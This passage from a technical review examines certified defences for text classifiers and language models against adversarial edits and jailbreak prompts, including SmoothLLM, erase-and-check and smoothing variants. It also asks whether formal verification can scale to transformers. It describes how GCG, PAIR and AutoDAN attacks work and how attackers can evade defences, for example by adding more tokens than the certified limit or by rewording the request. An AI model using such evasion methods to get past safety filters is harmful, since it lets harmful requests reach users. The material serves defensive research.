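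On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, LipsLev had a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that LipsLev is four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods because it needs only one pass through the network. Trying every edit soon becomes impractical, since a 200-character text using 26 letters and a space has about 11,000 variants one edit away and tens of millions two edits away.

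### Smoothing by deleting words

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) smooths a text classifier by deleting random words from each copy of the text.

Suppose each word disappears with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces one word. In 90% of copies the replaced word is missing, so the original and the altered text leave exactly the same words behind. Only the other 10% of copies can differ, and a class's share of the votes can fall by at most 10 percentage points. If the attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear in a fraction 0.9ʳ of the copies, and the share falls by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. A class that starts with 99% of the votes keeps a majority as long as

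0.99 − (1 − 0.9ʳ) > 0.5,

which holds for up to six words. Deletion also protects against insertions, because removing the inserted words restores the original text.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. Above a certain length, it keeps about the same number of words on average regardless of length. An attacker who adds or removes words also changes the rate, so Huang and colleagues derived a bound that allows for this. Because the rate depends only on length, their program only has to check each combination of insertions, deletions and replacements. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

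The table compares AdaptDel+ with a fixed deletion rate of 90%. All the classifiers are based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The radius is the average number of word edits a certificate covers, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, AdaptDel+ | Radius, fixed rate | Radius, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.25% | 56.22% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
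| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.48% | 88.06% | 2.35 | 2.77 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.02% | 96.93% | 5.03 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.16% | 95.09% | 4.94 | 10.69 |

The method works best for spam and unreliable news, probably because the evidence is spread over many words. It does much worse on reviews, where a few words can determine the rating and a deletion rate of 90% leaves a word such as "not" in only one copy in ten.

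Huang and colleagues also report that their certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier ones. Each additional word edit multiplies the number of texts covered by a few million, so the increase corresponds to about five more edits. Each of their certificates has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.1% in the main image experiments.

Huang and colleagues describe LipsLev's accuracy and guarantees as significantly smaller than AdaptDel's. LipsLev counts character edits and AdaptDel counts word edits, so their radii are not directly comparable. However, one character edit alters at most two words, as when deleting a space joins them, so a radius of 12 words covers any six character edits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning.

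### Verifying a classifier of sentence embeddings

The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition is designed to represent meaning more directly. Ladner and colleagues describe its two datasets, one of questions from users who want to know whether they are talking to a machine and one of medical queries. The designers produced variants of each relevant sentence by changing characters and words and by having Vicuna, a language model, rewrite the whole sentence. They used Sentence-BERT to convert the variants to embeddings of 30 numbers, then took the smallest box containing them. A small network with 128 ReLUs has to classify every point in the box as a relevant sentence.

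Two verifiers settled all 1,080 problems within the limit of 20 seconds per problem. They proved 418 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the designers had trained the networks against attacks within such boxes.

Neither figure applies directly to sentences. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and three variants of a sentence have the embeddings (0.1, 0.7), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4). The box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second. A fourth rewording at (0.35, 0.5) would be outside the box, so the proof wouldn't cover it. A sentence with the opposite meaning might have the embedding (0.2, 0.5), inside the box, where a network that satisfied the proof would give the wrong answer. A counterexample at (0.1, 0.4) might not correspond to any sentence. With 30 numbers, a box has about a billion corners, and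 the designers drew each box around a limited collection of variants.

The proof also does not cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the verified network. An attacker can change the embedding only by changing the text, and the benchmark does not bound how far a small change in wording can move the embedding. The designers suggest using verified networks to filter the inputs to larger language systems. The guarantee for such a filter would apply only to messages whose embeddings fall inside one of the verified boxes.

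## Certified defences against jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. In 2023, Zou, Kolter and colleagues showed that adding automatically found text to a prompt can overcome these refusals.

The attacker has more freedom here than in image classification, because the added text doesn't have to go unnoticed and can be longer than the request itself. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the defender only has to prove that harmful requests cannot pass as harmless ones, since users have no reason to make a harmless request look harmful.

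Several of the defences below have guarantees that hold only if a stated assumption about the attack or the model is true. Gaussian smoothing of images needs no such assumption.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted smoothing to prompts in *SmoothLLM*. Their program makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters a small percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge, which may be another language model or a list of phrases typical of refusals, classifies each response as jailbroken or not. The program then returns a random response from the majority or, if there is a tie, from those not jailbroken.

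Let α be the probability that one altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. The copies are independent, so the probability that the defence succeeds is the sum of

C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

over every t from N/2, rounded up, to N. C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. With five copies and α = 0.8, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five safe responses are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.33, which add up to 0.94. With α = 0.3, the sum is only 0.16. A single copy would have done better, at 0.3, so voting helps only when α is above one half.

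To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker has appended a "k-unstable" suffix to the request, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. α is then the probability that the random alterations change at least k of those characters. For a given k, this probability depends only on the lengths of the prompt and suffix, the number of alterations and the size of the alphabet.

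In their tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Altering 5% of the prompt changes eight characters, and on average between four and five of these are in the suffix. The table shows what this implies for three values of k, with an alphabet of 100 characters.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | α | Probability that ten copies succeed |
|---|---|---|
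| 2 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 66% |
| 8 | 0.009 | almost zero |

The guarantee therefore depends on k, a property of text that the attacker chooses. The defender doesn't know k for an incoming prompt, or even whether the prompt contains a suffix. Gaussian smoothing, by contrast, calculates a radius from the votes on the input it receives. SmoothLLM's theorem covers prompts that consist of a request and a k-unstable suffix, however the attacker found the suffix, rather than all perturbations within a radius of the input.

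The assumption is roughly right for suffixes generated by GCG, the automated attack of Zou and colleagues. Without a defence, these suffixes succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model, and on about half of those to Llama 2. With more than six copies and enough random replacements, SmoothLLM reduced both rates below 1%.

The theorem does not cover reworded requests because they have no fragile suffix, and a few typing errors rarely hide a sentence's meaning. PAIR, an automated attack that rewords requests in ordinary language, succeeded on 82% of requests to Vicuna and 50% of those to GPT-4. SmoothLLM reduced these rates to 47% and 25%.

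It also makes the model less useful, because the typing errors affect harmless prompts too. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the altered characters were next to each other and to 64.3% when they were scattered. With heavier alteration, Llama 2 sometimes replied that a garbled prompt made no sense, and the judge, which checks for a list of refusal phrases, counted this harmless reply as a jailbreak.

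### A probabilistic version of the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. They altered increasing numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts for Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters. The success rate fell gradually and never reached zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, it was close to

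0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of altered characters. This gives about 31% with no changes, 6% after five and 4% after six, and it levels off at 1.3%.

They therefore replaced the original assumption with a weaker one, that after k or more changes to the suffix the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The original assumption is the case ε = 0. The new lower bound on α is (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k of the altered characters fall in the suffix. Their formula also corrects a counting mistake in the one printed in *SmoothLLM*.

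In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and chooses ε = 0.05, for which the fitted curve gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the program alters 24. The probability that at least six of these fall in the suffix is about 0.98, so α is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, but by their formula three are enough, with a success probability of about 98%.

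This calculation treats an average over many prompts as if it applied to each one. A 5% success rate could mean that every suffix survives 5% of random alterations, in which case voting would almost eliminate the attack. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty survives nearly all alterations while the others always fail. Voting would fail against that suffix, no matter how many copies the program made. The new assumption is about individual suffixes, so the average success rate is not enough to establish it.

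The fitted numbers also apply only to one combination of model, attack and type of alteration. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, so the same guarantee requires a larger k or ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's framework can therefore cover reworded requests only by measuring how often a known rewording attack still succeeds after the prompt is altered. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

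### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proved a guarantee that does not depend on how fragile the attack is. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a program that labels a text as harmful or safe. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token (a word or piece of a word), without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit d. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

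Suppose d is 10 and an attacker adds six tokens to the end of a harmful request. The version with six tokens erased is the original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the method rejects the altered prompt, whatever the six tokens are. The same holds for every suffix of up to ten tokens, so the share of harmful requests that the method rejects under attack is at least the share that the filter classifies as harmful when there is no attack. Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate certified accuracy without running attacks. Certified accuracy on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test requests.

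The second figure may be too optimistic because the researchers trained DistilBERT on another 400 requests from the same collection. The collection is repetitive, and Robey and colleagues counted 24 requests in it on almost exactly the same topic. A filter can do well on such a test and still miss new kinds of harmful request.

A filter that labelled every prompt harmful would have a certified accuracy of 100% but would be useless, so the share of safe prompts accepted also matters. Repeated checks tend to lower that share. If a filter wrongly rejected 1% of texts, independently each time, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. The actual errors were much rarer, because they are not independent and because Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of safe prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with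 DistilBERT. But these prompts were easy cases written by ChatGPT, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie.

Requiring only one harmful label, instead of a majority, makes the guarantee much stronger. In the example with six added tokens, only one of the eleven versions is certain to be the original request, so a majority vote could still label the prompt harmless. Kumar and colleagues proved that voting on the same shortened versions cannot certify a suffix longer than d/2 tokens, and the limit is usually lower.

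The method can also handle text added in other places, but the number of checks grows quickly. For one block of up to d tokens inserted anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, it has to check about n × d versions. For up to d tokens scattered through the prompt, it has to check every way of erasing them. With d = 6, that means about 6,500 versions of a 14-token prompt and about 85 billion of a 200-token prompt. The test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, but checking one for six scattered tokens still took 28 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for two.

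Kumar and colleagues also tried faster methods without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions. It detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, although the original request was among the checked versions only about 30% of the time. The filter must therefore have flagged many versions that still contained part of the suffix or lacked the end of the request.

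The perturbation set contains only prompts that include the original request word for word, so it excludes rewording. If an attacker replaces one word of the request, erasing tokens cannot recover the original. The method still rejects the new wording if the filter classifies it as harmful, but the proof does not guarantee that the filter will do so. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

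### Hiding part of the prompt

In principle, smoothing can cover changes to the request too. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the system's own instructions intact but hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt. The model decides whether to refuse each copy, and the system follows the majority decision. Since ordinary models often misunderstand prompts with missing words, they first fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens.

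As with the deletion of words in the previous section, an attack cannot affect a copy that hides all the altered tokens. If each copy keeps s of the user's n tokens and an attacker replaces r of them, a copy hides all r with probability

ρ = C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

At most a fraction 1 − ρ of the copies can switch from refusal to compliance, so a majority still refuses if refusals initially lead by more than 2(1 − ρ).

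The theorem in the paper requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is too small and contradicts this proof. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one, ρ is 0.3. The theorem then requires a lead of 0.4, while the proof requires 1.4, which is impossible because the lead cannot exceed 1. A model that refuses the request unless it sees one particular token is a counterexample to the theorem. It refuses every copy of the original, so the lead is 1. Once the attacker replaces another token with that one, 70% of the copies contain it, and the majority changes from refusal to compliance.

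With 70% of the tokens kept, the proof cannot certify robustness to even one replacement, but Cheng and colleagues report a median certified radius of 8 tokens at this setting, and averages of 14.3 to 15.2 in another table. With 10% kept, they report a median of 28, but the proof supports a radius of at most 6. The published radii are therefore not valid certificates.

A corrected theorem would still cover only token replacements, because the proof compares two messages of equal length. The perturbation set would include a rewording that replaced few enough tokens and left the others in position, but it would exclude most rewordings and any suffix added to a request.

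The method may still work in practice. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three automated attacks, including TAP and AutoDAN, which produces fluent text. The table shows the attack success rate and the accuracy on harmless questions.

| Defence | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 96.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 74.3% |
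| 70% of tokens kept | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 94.1% |
| 50% of tokens kept | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 86.5% |

These figures need independent confirmation because the paper has other inconsistencies. It describes the last column as accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but another table lists MMLU accuracy as 67.9% when 70% of tokens are kept. The text also gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, but in the table 4.2 is its average radius.

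### Disrupting a prompt and rewriting it

Another way to limit the loss of usefulness is to repair the altered copies before they reach the model, as a denoiser does with noisy pictures. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced SmoothLLM's typing errors with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches.

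The program first alters random characters or words in each copy of the prompt. It then rewrites the copy using one of seven operations, which include correcting the spelling, translating, summarising and paraphrasing. A small neural network can choose the operation according to the prompt. The model answers every rewritten copy, and a majority vote over the answers decides whether to refuse. If the vote favours answering, the program answers the original prompt, so harmless users get a reply to what they wrote.

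The theorem again starts from α, here the probability that the model refuses one rewritten copy. To make the whole defence refuse with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact binomial sum shows that an α of about 0.70 is enough.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes α as given. It contains no perturbation set and no condition on the attack, so it applies to a reworded request only if the model already refuses most rewritten copies of it. Lin and colleagues try to derive α from q, the percentage of the prompt that the program alters. They assume that α rises by at least Lq and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how much a function can change, so it doesn't ensure that α rises. If an attack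 worked equally well at every value of q, α would stay constant, which is consistent with any Lipschitz constant.

The guarantee in the paper's title therefore concerns voting, and the evidence about jailbreaks comes from experiments. Lin and colleagues tested Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5. The table shows attack success rates for Vicuna. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several strategies. In the "PAIR, adapted" column, the attack targeted the defended model directly instead of the undefended one. The last column shows accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions.

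| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PAIR, adapted | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 28% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

The combined method was about as useful as the undefended model, losing 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points on the instruction test across the four models, while SmoothLLM lost 18 to 30. With ten copies it took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 for a single copy. With two copies it took 1.6 seconds and still stopped at least 99% of GCG attacks in a test with 5% of the prompt altered.

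PAIR succeeded least often against erase-and-check, although the defence's certificate doesn't cover rewording. Erase-and-check also halved Vicuna's score on harmless instructions, a much greater loss than Kumar and colleagues found with their simple safe prompts. So part of its success against PAIR probably comes from rejecting too many prompts.

### Attackers who know the defence

A certificate that depends on the attack being fragile is most doubtful when the attacker knows the defence and can look for text that still works against it. Robey and colleagues argue that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly because it needs gradients, which cannot be computed through random character changes followed by a vote. They therefore attacked a differentiable substitute that changes tokens instead of characters, and found that the resulting prompts worked no better on SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG prompts.

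This result is weak evidence that SmoothLLM is secure, because the attack targeted a substitute rather than SmoothLLM itself, and a better substitute might produce stronger prompts. Image defences with unusable gradients looked secure for the same reason until Athalye and colleagues found ways to work around the gradient problem.

Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter. Used alone, the filter detected every harmful test request without an attack and none after the attack added 20 tokens. With the full erase-and-check procedure, no suffix of that length can reduce the detection rate, even if the attacker knows every weight of the filter. This is the clearest benefit of a real certificate among these defences. But an attacker who knows that d is 20 can get around the guarantee by adding 21 tokens, or by rewording the request until the filter no longer detects it.

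Lin and colleagues used only PAIR for their own adapted test, because it needs no gradients. On Vicuna, the adapted version's success rate was 2 to 8 points higher than the ordinary version's. Every PAIR result in the paper is an even percentage, which suggests that the researchers used only 50 requests, so a difference of two points would be a single request. They also ran the same general method against each defence, and an attack designed around the rewriting step could do better.

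*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests six defences, including SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing, against attacks that work through meaning and are designed to fall outside the defences' assumptions. It distinguishes defences whose guarantees have a precise, checkable condition from those that make only empirical claims and leave their assumptions implicit. A condition is harder to check in advance if it depends on the attack. For example, a developer can measure how often GCG's suffixes still work after ten characters are changed, but the result gives no bound for later attacks.

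## Whether such guarantees can extend to language models

The guarantees in the previous section depend on how an attack or a filter behaves. A certificate like those for image classifiers would prove something about the language model itself. Since 2017, exact verifiers have progressed from very small networks to proving some properties of a large ImageNet classifier, so it is natural to hope that language models will follow. That hope rests on four premises:

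1. There is an exact statement of the property to prove.
2. There is a bounded set of prompts that includes the attacks that matter.
3. A verifier can compute useful bounds through a large transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.
4. A guarantee about one reply carries over to long conversations and to agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for guarantees of this kind. It argues that AI systems should come with a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, because tests cannot give enough confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day.

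### An exact property

For an image classifier, the property to prove is that the top class's margin stays positive throughout the perturbation set. A language model is also a classifier at each step, because it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A verifier could in principle prove that the highest-scoring token stays the same. But the property that matters for safety is that the whole reply is harmless, which doesn't depend on whether it begins with "Certainly" or "Sure".

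Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar example, a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, to show how hard it can be to write a specification. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so an exact definition would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

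A judge can make the property exact. For example, a second network could give each reply a harm score between 0 and 1, and the property could be that the score stays below 0.5. A proof would then establish only that the score stays below 0.5, and the second network can have adversarial examples of its own. If the judge is instead a list of refusal phrases, a reply that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions can still satisfy the property.

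In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses, measuring both false positives and false negatives. This comparison estimates how often a judge errs on replies like those in the sample, but does not bound its error on replies chosen to fool it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that any easier-to-measure substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching once a system optimises for it.

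They reply that many useful tasks have clearer specifications. When a language model translates a program from C to Rust, the new program should behave like the old one and contain none of a listed set of security flaws. Even here, the specification is easy to define only for some programs. A specification can also apply to a whole system when its parts have none. For example, one can define what it means for a car not to hit anyone, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in every picture. A third option is to specify a property stricter than necessary, which rules out some harmless behaviour along with the harmful.

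Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, so the problem is not unique to theirs. This is only partly convincing, because a panel of people can judge a sample of replies without the formal definition of harm that a proof needs.

### A bounded set of prompts

In one sense the second premise is obviously true, because a model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. These include every attack of that length, but also every ordinary question of that length that the model should answer. A proof about the whole set would need an exact rule for telling attacks from ordinary questions, which is the same difficulty as in the first premise.

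A smaller set around one known harmful request avoids this, because every member should get a refusal. But the sets researchers can describe, such as synonym substitutions and a few edits, leave out most rewordings.

Verifiers for transformers usually take a ball around one word's embedding and prove that the output stays the same throughout it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) acknowledges that such a ball may contain few meaningful words. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.5), "great" has (1.3, 0.6) and "bad" has (0.9, 0.3), and distance is the sum of the absolute differences. A certificate with a radius of 0.05 covers only "good". A radius of 0.4 reaches "great", but it also includes "bad", which is 0.3 away. A film review classifier that satisfied the larger certificate would give the same output if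 "bad" replaced "good".

Liu and colleagues suggest combining their verifier with methods that draw a box around words or sentences of similar meaning. Such boxes have the same gaps as the boxes around sentence embeddings discussed earlier.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

The third premise concerns computation, and the main obstacle is attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function turns token i's scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

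In the linear layers of earlier sections, the weights are fixed after training. In self-attention they depend on the input, which can make the output extremely sensitive to small changes. Suppose there are three tokens, each represented by a single number that serves as its query, key and value. If the numbers are 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores are all zero, so the weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first number changes to 0.1, the scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, the weights become about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and the output rises to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. If the other two numbers are 100 and −100, the same change moves the output to almost 100, which is almost 1,000 times the change in the input.

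The factor grows without limit as the other two numbers move apart, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for standard attention in general. When a token's numbers are all zero, how fast its output changes depends on the variance of the other tokens, and that variance can be arbitrarily large.

They also proposed a version that does have a finite constant. It replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and computes both with the same weights. Their ℓ2 bound for this version still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N log N. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 makes the bound about 17 times as large.

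Standard attention also has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction hardly matters in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs. That is correct, but the constant can still be too large to give a useful guarantee. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the bounds on it grow with both the sequence length and the size of the inputs.

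In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention and other parts of the transformer and limited the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They matched the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a margin of 1 would guarantee robustness only to changes of up to roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

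The model may be much less sensitive than this bound suggests, because the bound combines the worst cases of all the layers. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. A tighter method might therefore prove much stronger guarantees. In October 2026, however, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

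### Linear bounds for products and softmax

A verifier can use linear functions to bound the network over one small set of inputs, as CROWN does, so it does not need a constant that holds for all inputs. In attention, the nonlinear operations include products of two numbers that both vary.

Suppose a query entry q lies between q₁ and q₂, and a key entry k lies between k₁ and k₂. Both q − q₁ and k − k₁ are at least zero, so their product is too. Multiplying out gives

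qk ≥ k₁q + q₁k − q₁k₁.

The same reasoning with q₂ − q and k₂ − k gives

qk ≥ k₂q + q₂k − q₂k₂.

If the entries q and k both lie between 0 and 1, these lower bounds on their product are 0 and q + k − 1. The first is exact when both entries are 0, where the second gives −1, but it still gives 0 when both are 1, where the second is exact. The larger of the two is always the better bound, but taking a maximum is not linear, and considering each bound separately for every product would soon produce too many combinations.

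Liu and colleagues solve this by writing the maximum with a ReLU. If A and B are the two bounds, their maximum is A + relu(B − A). Replacing relu(x) with αx, for any α between 0 and 1, leaves the linear bound

(1 − α)A + αB.

This is a mixture of two valid lower bounds, so it is also valid. The verifier can choose α with a quick rule, as CROWN does, or search for the best values by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does. Upper bounds work the same way.

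To bound softmax, the verifier needs bounds for the exponential and for division. The exponential curves upwards, so a tangent line lies below it and a straight line between its end points lies above it. Between 0 and 1, eˣ is at least 1 + x and at most 1 + 1.72x. The function 1/s also curves upwards for positive s, so the verifier can bound it in the same way and then multiply using the product bounds above. The layer then multiplies the resulting weights by the values, which also vary. Each step adds some error, so the next attention layer starts from wider ranges.

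### The sizes that verifiers can handle

Liu and colleagues tested their method on transformers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, all of which classified reviews as positive or negative. The perturbation set was a ball around the embedding of a single word. At six layers, the search certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those of an earlier method that always uses the same bound for each product, and the quick rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large. With one layer, the radii differed little.

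The table shows the average time in seconds to find the largest radius that each method could certify, on sentences from film reviews.

| Model | Earlier method | Quick rule | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Liu and colleagues expect the search to scale to more complex models because it takes a roughly constant multiple of the earlier method's time. But the earlier method took about 190 times as long for six layers as for one. Longer texts also make scaling harder because every token interacts with every other. A layer with 512 numbers per token needs about 200,000 query-key products for 20 tokens and about 51 billion for 10,000.

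The test models were also simpler than a modern language model. They labelled texts instead of writing them, and the one- to six-layer models left out the part of the usual normalisation step that divides each token's numbers by their spread. Brau and colleagues point out that this division can magnify changes without limit as the spread approaches zero.

Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split the work of α,β-CROWN between two graphics processors, using two techniques developed for training large models. The first divides the calculations as well as the weights. It halved peak memory on a very wide network with one hidden layer, but relied on interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds, which made the final bounds on deeper networks too loose to be useful.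 The second stores half the weights on each processor and assembles each layer only when the verifier needs it. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide, plain networks.

The second technique did not help with branch and bound, because the weights used little of the memory. For one MNIST network, the weights took up about 1.5 megabytes and the adjustable slopes α about 1.5 gigabytes, because the verifier keeps separate slopes for each subproblem. The only transformer in the tests had two blocks and about 75,000 parameters. Its weights took up 0.3 megabytes, but verification used about a gigabyte on each processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes between processors as a next step.

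Newhouse and colleagues mention an optimiser for training models with a trillion parameters, 13 million times as many as this transformer has. Parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, but the gap is so large that modest savings in memory won't close it.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", even for a small model with a few billion parameters. Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant to the program that runs. The rounding attacks on certificates described earlier support this concern, although Murray's remedy shows that a certifier can allow for rounding in small networks.

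Some supporters of formal methods doubt that it is practical to bound a transformer's behaviour from its weights. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discusses such methods in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and writes that for transformers "this approach isn't likely to be practical". Research on the approach continues. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, co-written by Kolter, on branch and bound for general nonlinear functions, which include the products and exponentials in attention.

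Randomised smoothing does not need the third premise, because it only requires running the model. It still needs the first two, and its certificates cover only the changes for which someone has worked out a suitable kind of noise.

### From one reply to many

Even a perfect guarantee about single replies may not cover a conversation. A harmful plan can consist of steps that are each harmless alone, and a user can ask about them one at a time. An attacker can also use each reply to choose the next message. An agent's prompt grows to include web pages and files that someone else may have written, so a perturbation set around the user's first message no longer contains the model's full input.

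Small failure probabilities also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification in that model for n steps, it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of error at each step, whatever happened earlier. An average error rate measured on unrelated single prompts does not establish this, because an attacker can steer the conversation towards situations in which the model fails.

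Agents also change what a specification must describe. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish properties of a system's outputs from properties of the outcomes. A command to delete a folder is harmless if the folder holds temporary files and disastrous if it holds the only copy of a hospital's records. The output is the same in both cases, so a proof about outcomes requires a model of the world in which the command runs.

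Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. As with a convex relaxation, a proof can rely on a bound instead of an exact value. For example, the model might predict only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

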